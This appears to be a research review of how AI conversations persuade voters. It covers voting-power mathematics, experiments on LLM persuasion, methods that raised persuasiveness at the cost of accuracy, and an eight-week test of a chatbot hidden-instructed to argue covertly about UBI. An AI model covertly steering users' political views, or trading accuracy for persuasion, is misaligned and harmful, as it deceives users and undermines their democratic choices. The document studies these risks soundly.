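One AI model that advises many voters is a shared influence of this kind. Suppose 300,000 of the million voters ask for advice, and the advice changes each person's chance of choosing A by one percentage point. If everyone has a different adviser, and each adviser is equally likely to lean either way, the net effect is typically only five or six votes. If they all ask the same model and it leans towards A, each voter is influenced no more strongly than before, but A gains about 3,000 votes, or six standard deviations, and is almost certain to win. Using several models would reduce this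 effect only if their leanings differed.

Häggström, Kalai and Mossel (2004), in *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority*, provide a way to describe such cases. They consider Condorcet's assumption of independence quite unrealistic and distinguish a voter's influence from what they call the voter's *effect*:

effect = P(A wins, given that this voter chooses A) − P(A wins, given that this voter chooses B)

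If votes are independent, a voter's influence and effect are equal. Now suppose three or more people always vote the same way and choose the better option with probability p. Nobody is ever pivotal, so every influence is 0, but every effect is 1 because each vote always matches the outcome. The group is right with probability p whatever its size, because it contains only one independent judgement.

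Häggström and colleagues also mention a non-voting observer who attends a committee and is likely to convince its members. The observer has a large effect but no influence in the technical sense, because no voting rule counts the observer's opinion. An AI adviser would be in the same position, so checking who holds the votes would not reveal any problem.

Majority rule provably still works with correlated votes if every voter's effect is small enough. For example, if each voter chooses the better option 55 percent of the time and no effect exceeds 0.01, the majority is right at least 95 percent of the time. If effects can be as large as 0.2, the guarantee falls to 10 percent. A large effect is a sign that votes are moving together, but the cause could be an adviser, a news story or a sensible argument that everyone has heard.

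Other rules that give all voters equal power have no such guarantee. For example, suppose nine voters are split into three groups of three, and the option that wins two groups wins overall. If A gets three votes in one group and one vote in each of the others, A has five of the nine votes but loses by two groups to one. If this pattern of votes is fixed and voters are assigned to its nine positions at random, each voter chooses A with probability 5/9, yet A always loses. The layered rule that resists small coalitions well has the same weakness, and an influencer who can coordinate people's votes could exploit it.

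### What the coin-toss model gets wrong

If a million voters each tossed a coin to choose, the margin would be under 2,000 votes, or 0.2 percentage points, in about 95 percent of elections. Real margins are usually much wider. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) tested the coin-toss model on American and European elections and rejected it, finding that the chance of a decisive vote is approximately proportional to 1/n, not 1/√n. This agrees with the previous section's formula, f(½)/n. In an even race with a 2-point forecast error, that formula gives each of the million voters about a 1 in 50,000 chance of being decisive, compared with 1 in 1,250 under the coin-toss model.

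Real electorates are rarely split evenly. If each of a million independent voters had a 51 percent chance of choosing A, A would expect to win by 20,000 votes. The chance that one voter would be pivotal would be less than 1 in 10⁸⁰. Neither 1,000 controlled voters nor a push of 0.13 points would make any practical difference to A's chance of winning.

The other problem is that votes are correlated even without an influencer. The economy, a scandal or a candidate's performance can move millions of people in the same direction. Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002), in *The mathematics and statistics of voting power*, point out that the uncertainty in the average vote shrinks as 1/√n if people toss coins, but can shrink much more slowly in other models. A simple way to include this is to add a shared uncertainty, σ, that affects everyone alike:

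standard deviation of the vote share ≈ √(σ² + 1/(4n))

As n grows, only the second term shrinks toward zero. The table shows how many percentage points a push of 0.13 points adds to A's chance of winning an even race, first with coin tosses alone and then with a shared uncertainty of 2 points.

| Voters | Gain with coin tosses alone | Gain with shared uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
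| 101 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1,001 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 10,001 | 10.3 | 2.5 |
| 1,000,001 | 49.5 | 2.6 |

A majority vote still amplifies a shared push, but by a factor of about 20 instead of 380. Most of this amplification is already present with a thousand voters, and adding more hardly changes the result because other influences besides the influencer's push also move people together.

The estimate for coalitions shrinks in the same way. Controlling 1,000 voters adds about 500 votes, or 0.05 percent of the total. In an even race with 2 points of shared uncertainty, that raises the chance of winning from 50 percent to about 51 percent, rather than to 84 percent.

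Kahn, Kalai and Linial's theorem also depends on voters choosing independently. Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani cite a 2019 extension to independent voters who lean either way by any amount, although the coalition is then slightly larger and may be able to force only one of the two results. But if everyone outside a coalition of less than half the voters always votes the same way, the coalition cannot change a majority decision, and whoever persuaded the others would have decided the vote.

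Control is also much stronger than persuasion. Controlled voters always do what the influencer wants, whereas Kalla and Broockman found that late contact in general elections had an average effect of 0.13 points. Controlling 1,000 people gains 500 votes. Gaining that many by persuasion would take about 385,000 contacts at 0.13 points, or about 15,500 at the 3.23 points they found for ballot measures. Similarly, a single decider has an influence of 1, but this helps only an influencer who can change that person's mind. A message that moves people by 3 points on average would improve the influencer's chance with one evenly torn decider by about 3 points, if that person responded like an average voter. If everyone received the same message and shared uncertainty were 2 points, it would raise the chance of winning an even majority vote by more than 40 points.

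The main result that survives from the simple model is the difference between controlling one voter and weakly influencing all of them. Controlling one person determines the outcome if that person decides alone, but has almost no effect in a large electorate, even after correcting for correlation. A weak message that reaches everyone can affect a close majority vote more than it would affect a single decider, but its advantage depends on how close the vote is and how much else is moving voters at the same time.

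## How strongly AI conversations persuade

A small effect on every voter can decide a close election, so it matters how persuasive a capable AI could be. Late campaign contact in American general elections changes about 0.13 votes per 100 people contacted. Conversations with an AI have moved opinions by 10 points or more on a 100-point scale. Some of that gap is real, but some of it arises because the campaign figure measures votes, while the AI figure measures answers that paid participants gave minutes after a conversation.

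Until 2025, there was little evidence that AI persuaded better than people did. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans. Most of its estimates were for GPT-3 or GPT-4. Larger experiments with newer models have since found a difference.

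### Candidates in three elections

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had AI models argue for candidates before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The 2,306 American participants first placed themselves on a scale from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump). They then named the issue or personal quality that mattered most to them and explained why. The model received these answers and argued for Harris or Trump, chosen at random. After three rounds of conversation, lasting about eight minutes, participants marked the scale again and said how they would vote if the election were that day.

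| Election | Participants | Gap on the 0–100 preference scale | Gap in stated vote, percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 | 3.1 for Harris, 2.2 for Trump |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 | 8.4 for Mark Carney, 9.8 for Pierre Poilievre |
| Poland, 2025 (first round) | 2,118 | 9.9 | 9.5 for Rafał Trzaskowski, 6.3 for Karol Nawrocki |

The Canadian and Polish figures are for the standard version of the AI, which half of the Canadians and a quarter of the Poles talked to. Each gap is the difference between people who talked to one candidate's AI and people who talked to the rival's. If the two AIs were equally persuasive, each moved people by half the gap, which is 1.1 to 1.5 points for the American vote. Comparing the same people's answers before and after the conversation gives similar figures, 2.1 points for the Harris AI and 1.4 for the Trump AI.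 One presidential advertisement moved stated vote choice by 0.7 points in the 2016 surveys and 0.8 in 2020, so the American conversation had about twice the effect of one advertisement.

The American models also tried to raise turnout among their own candidate's supporters and lower it among the opponent's. Stated likelihood of voting rose by about 2.5 points on a 100-point scale among their candidate's supporters but did not detectably change among the opponent's.

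A fourth experiment used a 2024 Massachusetts ballot question on legalizing psychedelic drugs. Among 193 people without a strong opinion, those whose AI argued for a yes vote ended up 22.7 points higher on a 100-point scale of support than those whose AI argued for a no vote (95 percent interval 17.0 to 28.5). The AI also moved strong opponents 14.8 points towards yes, compared with opponents who had a control conversation, though that comparison included only 99 people.

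Effects were smallest for two very famous candidates and largest for a question with no party label, as the informational account of persuasion predicts. Canadian voters, for their part, had less than two months to get to know Carney as his party's leader before the election. This pattern is only suggestive, because the experiments differed in other ways too.

Lin and colleagues questioned the Americans again more than a month later, and 84 percent replied. On average, a person who had moved 10 points during the conversation was still about 3.4 points from where they started. People who moved may have been drifting that way already, though Lin and colleagues think this unlikely because only about eight minutes separated the first two answers. Comparing the two randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. That comparison gave a similar estimate, with 26 percent of the effect on candidate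 preference remaining, but it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

### Why scale points are not votes

Suppose 100 people vote for whichever candidate they place on their side of 50. An average shift of 2 points on the scale can then mean almost anything:

| What happens | Average shift | Votes that switch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 100 people move from 100 to 98 | 2 points | 0 |
| Four people move from 25 to 75 and the rest stay put | 2 points | 4 |
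| All 100 people move from 51 to 49 | 2 points | 100 |

Converting scale points into votes would require knowing where people started and who moved. One referee made this point in the published reviews of Rand's *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the manuscript behind the candidate experiments, and asked how many participants had crossed 50. Two other referees, Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, asked what a score of 50 meant, since it could come from someone who liked both candidates equally, disliked both equally or had no interest in either.

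Scale points and percentage points are still easy to mix up. In a *Nature* commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) compared a shift of 2 to 3 scale points with an estimate that political advertising changes vote choices by less than one percentage point, and suggested that AI persuasion "operates on a different scale". The stated-vote figures are a fairer basis for that comparison. They happen to be close to the scale figures in all three elections, but researchers cannot use that similarity to convert scale points into votes elsewhere.

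Participants' stated votes are also an imperfect guide to how they would actually vote, because they gave them right after hearing one side, without a reply from the other side or weeks of further campaigning. Opinions on policy are an even weaker guide to votes for a candidate. In a referendum, though, supporting a policy and voting for it are nearly the same thing, so the experiments on policy opinions are more relevant to a direct vote on an AI's aims than to a presidential election.

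### What makes a model more persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest set of these experiments. In them, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom had more than 91,000 persuasive conversations with 19 AI models about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked to an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. They report the differences in percentage points, which here means points on the agreement scale, not the percentage of people who changed sides.

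They then tested what would make a model more persuasive:

| Change | Gain, in scale points | Effect without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten times the computing power in the model's main training (predicted) | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Choosing each reply with a persuasion model, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| The same, commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Instructions to provide facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Personalization | 0.4 | 8.5 |

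The second and third rows are a form of post-training, which adapts a model after its main training. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the persuader drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. With this help, a model small enough to run on a laptop persuaded at least as well as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51 percent, but training a model to imitate successful conversations had almost no effect.

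Ordinary product updates can also make a model more persuasive. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though only OpenAI knows what changed between them. That difference is slightly larger than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

Researchers tested eight sets of instructions for the model. Telling it to use facts and evidence worked best, and was 27 percent more effective than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques from research on human persuasion, appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing people out with sympathetic questions, did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive. Personalization helped reliably but never by more than 1 point, whether the researchers put personal details in the model's instructions or built them into its training.

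These gains came with lower accuracy. Automated fact-checking, which agreed well with professional fact-checkers, rated 81 percent of all claims as accurate. But for the newer version of GPT-4o, the share fell from 78 percent to 62 percent when the instructions asked for facts. The most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training had an estimated effect of 15.9 points on average and 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at first, and 30 percent of its claims were inaccurate.

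Falsehoods do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author of both the British and the candidate studies, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". A model that has to produce many claims may run short of true ones.

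Talking with GPT-4o also moved people about 3 points more than reading a 200-word message it wrote, which moved them by 6.1 points. Argyle and colleagues had found no such advantage, possibly because their conversations contained nearly the same arguments as their messages.

### Against campaign videos and champion debaters

A 10-point effect shows that AI is unusually persuasive only if a human persuader would achieve less under the same conditions. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) made that comparison with campaign videos in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. In August 2025 they recruited 12,988 people online. Some participants watched an advocate's video of 30 to 60 seconds on whether illegal immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition, and others discussed the issue with one of four models. Compared with an unrelated video, the conversations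 had an average effect of 0.203 and the advocate's video had an effect of 0.135.

Chen and colleagues call these figures scale points, but they scored each person 1 for supporting the policy and 0 for anything else, so the conversations added 20.3 supporters per 100 people and the video added 13.5. These figures are not comparable with points on Hackenburg's agreement scale, even though both studies asked about policies.

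The AI's lead of about 7 supporters per 100 is statistically clear, but the conversation also took up more of people's attention than the one-minute video. The chatbot typically wrote 614 words over seven turns, far more than anyone can say in a minute. In the group's 2025 experiment on the same tuition policy, a three-minute video did about as well as an older model, so the newer models' lead may be partly due to the shorter video.

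The comparison on a second issue, the minimum wage, is weaker because a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page. Chen and colleagues used an earlier experiment to estimate that the video would have persuaded 5.9 people per 100, compared with 13.6 for the AI. In November 2025 they tested newer models on 6,157 people, without a human comparison. On average, the models persuaded between 11.8 people per 100 (Grok 4) and 18.7 (Claude Sonnet 4.5), but the margins of error were too wide to rank the models reliably. Both experiments measured opinions only immediately afterwards.

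Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran a tougher comparison in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They matched participants in real time with an AI or a human persuader, without saying which, to discuss one of ten British policy questions by text. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included winners of a tournament with 1,154 entrants, as well as 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, got about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table gives effects on a 0–100 agreement scale, compared with a non-political conversation.

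| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | AI's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written at any point. It may have helped a little, but the improvement was not statistically significant. No human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Of the people who at first opposed a position, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the different groups of humans. That figure counts people who changed sides, so it is a better guide to how a referendum might go than the average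 shift is.

The contest favoured the AI in some respects. Everyone communicated in writing with strangers, and the human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. A canvasser who can talk, or a friend the voter trusts, might do better.

### Is it the number of claims?

An unrestricted AI replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tested a version that waited as long as a debater and wrote messages of about the same length. The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (interval -1.7 to 1.6).

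They attribute this to the number of factual claims each persuader could fit into a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims and the restricted version about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the differences in average effect. Participants also rated the restricted AI much lower on the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned, but only somewhat lower on how well it understood them.

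Other experiments support this account. In the 2025 British study, instructions and training that led models to make more claims also tended to make them more persuasive. When Lin and colleagues told some models to avoid facts and evidence, the gap on the preference scale fell from about 10 points to 4 in Canada and 2 in Poland. Removing personalization in Poland made no clear difference.

Persuasion does not rise in proportion to the number of claims, probably because later claims add less than earlier ones. In the 2025 experiments, each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. At that rate, the restricted AI would have lost 7.5 points by leaving out 25 claims, but it lost only 4.2.

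Coaching raised the debaters' number of claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54 percent, which implies an increase from roughly three to between four and five. The restricted AI made more than twice as many and persuaded no better. Something besides the number of claims must have helped the debaters or held the AI back. The speed test does not show what it was, because slowing the AI and shortening its messages changed several things at once.

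Chen and colleagues found the most direct evidence against the account. They copied the British study's instructions to provide facts, but this did not make the models more persuasive overall. The instructions seemed to help Claude and Grok, but they cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 supporters per 100 people, even though its replies then relied more on sources and numbers. Across 4,790 conversations, how prominent such evidence was had almost no relationship with how much people were persuaded. These results may still be compatible with the British study's, because Chen and colleagues rated the prominence of evidence instead of counting claims. They also suggest that forbidding a model to use facts, as Lin and colleagues did, might make its arguments worse in other ways.

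Even if more claims do persuade better, the reason is unclear. Each claim might add a little, or a long list might look like a strong case whatever it contains. A longer list might also be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. That would help explain why personalization adds so little, since a model that offers 37 claims needs less tailoring to include one that works.

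Listeners in the 2026 experiments were poor at filtering out errors. They were about as likely to think their partner had made things up whether few or many of the partner's claims were false. The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims.

### From opinions to actions

People can change their answer on a survey without acting on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether talking to an AI could lead people to act, using eight real British petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. Their two experiments collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 people. After talking to an AI for about seven minutes, participants could go to a separate website and sign a petition with their name and email address. The researchers counted participants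 as having signed only if they completed every step.

The AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a conversation that was not about politics. These figures measure what people did, so they avoid the problem with attitude scales. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found a similar result for fundraising when they let 2,888 people donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI by 21.3 pence.

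Different versions of the AI were best at changing opinions and at getting people to sign petitions. In the second petition experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight strategies. Providing information about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting people to sign, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Letting the model combine all the techniques raised signing the most, by 23.7 points. They found no correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signing in either experiment, but with only 15 conditions in the first and eight in the second, they could easily have missed a moderate one.

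Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the increase in signing came mostly from people who already supported it. In an election, these effects resemble winning over an opponent and getting a supporter to vote, so someone trying to sway the result might want different conversations with different people.

Signing a petition or giving away a few pence is easy, and participants did it immediately after the conversation. Voting usually happens later and takes more effort. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, the researchers offered participants a new £1 bonus, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave away.

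### What is left of minimal effects

Rand told Scientific American that the findings go against the common view that political minds are extremely hard to change. He is right about policy opinions, at least in the short term. Klapper thought people had four defences against persuasion: selective listening, biased interpretation, forgetting and like-minded groups. In these experiments many people changed their answers after hearing a good case against their opinion, so biased interpretation cannot be as strong a defence as Klapper believed. But the researchers paid people to listen and usually questioned them before they could talk to anyone else, which removed most of the other defences.

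Most of the change in opinion after a conversation with an AI seems to disappear early, but a small part lasts much longer. In the 2025 British study, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues went back to people who had talked to an AI or a human persuader five to ten months earlier, and 2,782 of them rated the same policies again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which they could not distinguish from zero. If the AI's effect had kept fading as fast as in the first month, less than 2 percent of it would have remained after five months, instead of about 14 percent.

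For presidential votes, the new evidence hardly contradicts the old. One conversation moved Americans' stated vote by perhaps 1.5 points. Lin and colleagues estimate that the share of the effect remaining after a month ranged from about a third for candidate preference to three-fifths for voting for Trump, which would leave 0.5 to 0.9 points. Kalla and Broockman's interval for personal contact late in a general election runs from -0.50 to 1.66 points, so a human canvasser might do as well. The results from Canada, Poland and Massachusetts challenge the minimal-effects thesis more, but earlier research gave more reason to expect persuasion in those contests.

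None of these experiments measured how people actually voted. They also do not show how far the effects of repeated conversations add up, which an eight-week field experiment has begun to test. Lin and colleagues built an AI for each candidate, but no participant talked to both, so the effect of hearing from opposing AIs is untested. If the second conversation undid the first, two equally capable AIs would leave the vote roughly where it started. A side would then gain an advantage if its opponent had no AI or could not reach the same voters.

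## How often AI persuasion reaches voters

Researchers paid people to have nearly all the AI conversations described in the previous section. Outside an experiment, a chatbot can persuade a voter only if politics comes up, and most people use chatbots for other things.

A company that controls a popular chatbot could try to make it bring up politics unprompted. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated topics. Users noticed at once, but a subtler attempt might go unnoticed. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how much such an attempt would achieve.

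### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot service, with web search, voice chat and a choice of two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, of whom 4,423 joined. Participants used the service for at least four weeks to get used to it. In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups:

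- 1,422 people got a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their own view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions.
- 1,106 people got the same chatbot without the instruction.
- 632 people also got the ordinary chatbot, but had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI during the final survey.

The model had a hidden instruction to wait until a conversation touched on a topic like jobs, taxes or automation, then mention UBI in passing and add a sentence or two for or against it. It could do this at most once per conversation, and had to leave UBI out if no opening came up. Participants in every group earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

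UBI was meant to be an easy test because few Americans have firm opinions about it, politicians in both parties have supported similar ideas, and it is relevant to everyday questions about money. The table shows how far people moved towards the side the chatbot argued, with 95 percent intervals in brackets. The last row counts support for a $1,500 monthly payment as a yes vote and any other answer as a no.

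| Measure | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attitude to UBI, in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Attitude to UBI, on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Yes-or-no vote, in percentage points | 1 (-1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

One open conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert argument. The covert effect is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which counts only movement in the intended direction (p = 0.025), and it did not show up in any of seven weekly surveys. The experiment is good evidence that any covert effect was small, but weaker evidence that there was one. The researchers cancelled a survey planned for four weeks later because the initial effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of either effect lasted.

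### Why exposure explains only part of the gap

The chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up UBI, mentioning it in about 3.4 percent of its conversations with the covert group. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen a mention. Velez and colleagues then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and put suggested economic topics on the home page. They estimate that reaching the same number of people without these changes would have taken another 11 weeks. Even with the changes, 40 percent of the group never encountered UBI.

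If low exposure were the whole explanation, the people who heard the argument would have moved about as far as those in the open conversation. The complier average causal effect estimates how far they moved. Being in the covert group made a person 51 percentage points more likely to have at least one conversation that argued the intended side. Dividing the whole group's effect of 0.034 by 0.51 gives about 0.07 standard deviations for those who heard the argument, and the researchers report 0.068.

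The effect therefore falls from 0.36 for an open conversation to 0.068 for people who heard the covert argument, and to half that, 0.034, for the whole covert group. Even if every participant had heard the covert argument, it would have been only about a fifth as effective as an open conversation.

One likely reason is that the chatbot said less about UBI in covert conversations. The sentences that named UBI totaled 54 words in a typical covert conversation and 212 in a typical open one. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models generally persuade more when they make more factual claims, and a passing remark has room for few. When the chatbot argued against UBI, it also tended to concede the policy's benefits first.

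Fading probably contributed too, because the researchers questioned people immediately after the open conversation, while some of the covert group had last heard about UBI weeks earlier. Among participants whose conversations had offered an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before the final survey, the estimated effect on those who heard the argument was 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.087 for openings in the past week. The researchers did not control when openings arose, so this pattern is only suggestive.

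The experiment by Velez and colleagues provides little evidence on whether hearing an argument more often makes it more persuasive. They used people's earlier conversations to predict who would give the chatbot the most chances to persuade them. The top third later had 1.87 persuasive conversations each, against 0.78 in the bottom third, but their views shifted no more. Even if the effect had grown in proportion to the number of conversations, the top third would have shifted only about 0.03 standard deviations more than the bottom third, too little for this experiment to detect.

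An earlier test on the same service shows that a chatbot can persuade people even when its aim is hidden. In July the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. It argued to half of them that social media is good for mental health and gave the other half a balanced account. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations more than the balanced one. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10, and by nine weeks it was no longer detectable. The chatbot's purpose was as well hidden as in the UBI experiment, but here the conversation was certain to be about the subject it was meant to persuade people on.

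### What the users noticed

People in the covert group were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it to a friend (by 0.13 points on a five-point scale) or to keep using it (by 0.14 points). Their trust in the service and the number of messages they sent did not detectably change, though the weekly payment gave them a reason to stay.

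The attempt to persuade was much more obvious in the open conversation. Compared with people who had chatted about an unrelated topic, participants rated the open chatbot 1.55 standard deviations higher on trying to persuade them, and the covert chatbot 0.13 higher. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company seeking a larger effect would have to argue more often or more forcefully, and that users would then be more likely to notice and leave. The risk of losing users deters a company only if they have another chatbot to move to. Outside auditors could also detect the change if they regularly put the same questions to the chatbot.

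Some features of the experiment probably made persuasion easier than usual. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on a polarized issue or in a prominent election. Payments and suggested topics also created more chances to persuade than ordinary use would. On the service, 1.8 percent of conversations touched on economic problems and 4.5 percent on everyday money and work, but only 0.3 percent touched on immigration and 0.04 percent on abortion.

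Other features may have made the covert chatbot less persuasive than one a determined company could build. The researchers deliberately gave it a restrained instruction and did not train the models to be more persuasive. In the British experiments, such training raised persuasiveness by up to half. The researchers also did not test whether a chatbot that drew on slanted sources would be more persuasive. Participants had used the chatbot for only a few weeks, and the consent form had warned them that they might see persuasive material.

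### Reach varies more than persuasiveness

The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes a general case for studying reach. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but a highly persuasive message is rarely ten times as persuasive as an average one. An average message with a very large audience will therefore usually change more minds than a highly persuasive one with a typical audience.

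Acceptance also has less room to grow than reach. A message that persuades 10 people in every 100 could become at most ten times as effective, while one that reaches one voter in 200 could in principle reach 200 times as many.

Reach and persuasive power are not independent, though. A brief remark about UBI in a conversation about taxes reaches people who would never agree to discuss UBI, but it persuades them much less than a full discussion would. Velez and colleagues' covert chatbot gained reach but lost most of its persuasive power. Counting the people who encounter a message can therefore be misleading when some people read one sentence and others talk for ten minutes.

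### The cost of a changed mind

A campaign can also buy conversations. Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of persuasion by dividing the price of reaching one person by the lasting effect on that person. They used the effect from the tuition experiment, which was about 5 percentage points for both the chatbot and the video.

They tried three ways of recruiting people to talk to the chatbot: a Meta advertisement that offered no payment, one that offered $1, and Prolific, a company that supplies paid survey participants. For comparison, they calculated the cost of showing people a video as an unskippable YouTube advertisement.

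| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect, in points | Cost per changed mind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid Meta invitation | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta invitation with reward | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper largely because of Chen and colleagues' assumptions. They assumed that in a real campaign the video advertisement would keep only 1 percent of its experimental effect, the lowest of their 12 experts' estimates, while the chatbot would keep all of its own. If the advertisement kept 14 percent, the experts' median estimate, it would cost about $7 per changed mind. Chen and colleagues also assumed a price of $50 per thousand viewings, based on what practitioners had recently paid, although Google's figures ranged from $2.70 to $8.10. At Google's prices,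 the advertisement would cost only $5 to $16 per changed mind even if it kept just 1 percent of its effect.

Their figure of $100 is still believable, because Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw's analysis of election results implies about $200 per additional vote for television. Newer models might also make the chatbot cheaper. Those tested in August 2025 won over about 20 people per 100 on the same policy, up from 13, which would cut the cost by about a third if the same fraction of that effect lasted. It is still unclear which method is cheaper. All the chatbot figures concern opinions about one policy, and changing someone's vote for a candidate would probably cost more.

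Chen and colleagues were more confident that chatbots would be hard to scale. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a chatbot that talked to all of them would change about 5,500 minds. If half of American adults saw the Meta advertisement with the reward and responded at the same rate as in the trial, about 1.1 million would have a real conversation and 57,000 would change their minds. At the trial's prices, this would cost roughly $4 million. But only about 6,000 of the 57,000 would be voters in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, where Harris needed nearly 115,000 voters to switch in 2024.

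A real campaign might also get a lower response, because a university ran these advertisements and people tend to trust universities more than other sponsors. Participants from Meta were also less engaged in their conversations than those from Prolific, so the assumption of a full 5-point effect is doubtful.

### Voters who ask a chatbot

Some voters start the conversation themselves, which costs a campaign nothing. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports on 250,000 conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot, during one week in late September. About 5.75 percent of US conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51 percent were about elections or voting. Only about 0.01 percent, or roughly 25 conversations in a sample of that size, asked whom or what to vote for. On Velez and colleagues' service, 0.74 percent of conversations between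 August and late September were about the midterms.

Election-related use rose sharply as the vote approached. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that about 10 percent of US conversations on Election Day touched on politics, and more than 5 percent were about elections or voting, ten times the September share. In 2024, election-related activity made up less than 0.5 percent of use across the company's products, rising to just over 1 percent in the weeks before the US election, according to a summary of Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024*. The timing matters because any effect of a conversation on Election Day has only hours to fade before the person votes.

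These are shares of conversations, and the share of voters reached could be much larger. In the UBI experiment, the chatbot brought up the policy in 3.4 percent of conversations but reached 60 percent of people, because each person had about 65 conversations. At Claude's September rate, 65 conversations would include an average of 0.33 about elections. As many as a third of people who had 65 conversations might therefore have discussed elections at least once, or far fewer if a small number of enthusiasts had most of those conversations.

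Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, a separate analysis of Anthropic's data, also found that users got information rather than recommendations. But information can also persuade, and in the British experiments the AI was most persuasive when it was instructed to provide facts. The 0.01 percent who asked for a recommendation are therefore a poor measure of how many people a chatbot could influence.

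People asked for help deciding much more often in judicial races and on ballot measures. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) also describes voters who relied on chatbots for minor races with little news coverage. In the field experiments, ordinary campaign contact moved the most votes in contests without a party label. AI persuasion may therefore be most likely both to reach voters and to be accepted in these kinds of contests. In presidential and Senate races, however, the people who discuss politics with a chatbot may be the engaged voters who are hardest to persuade.

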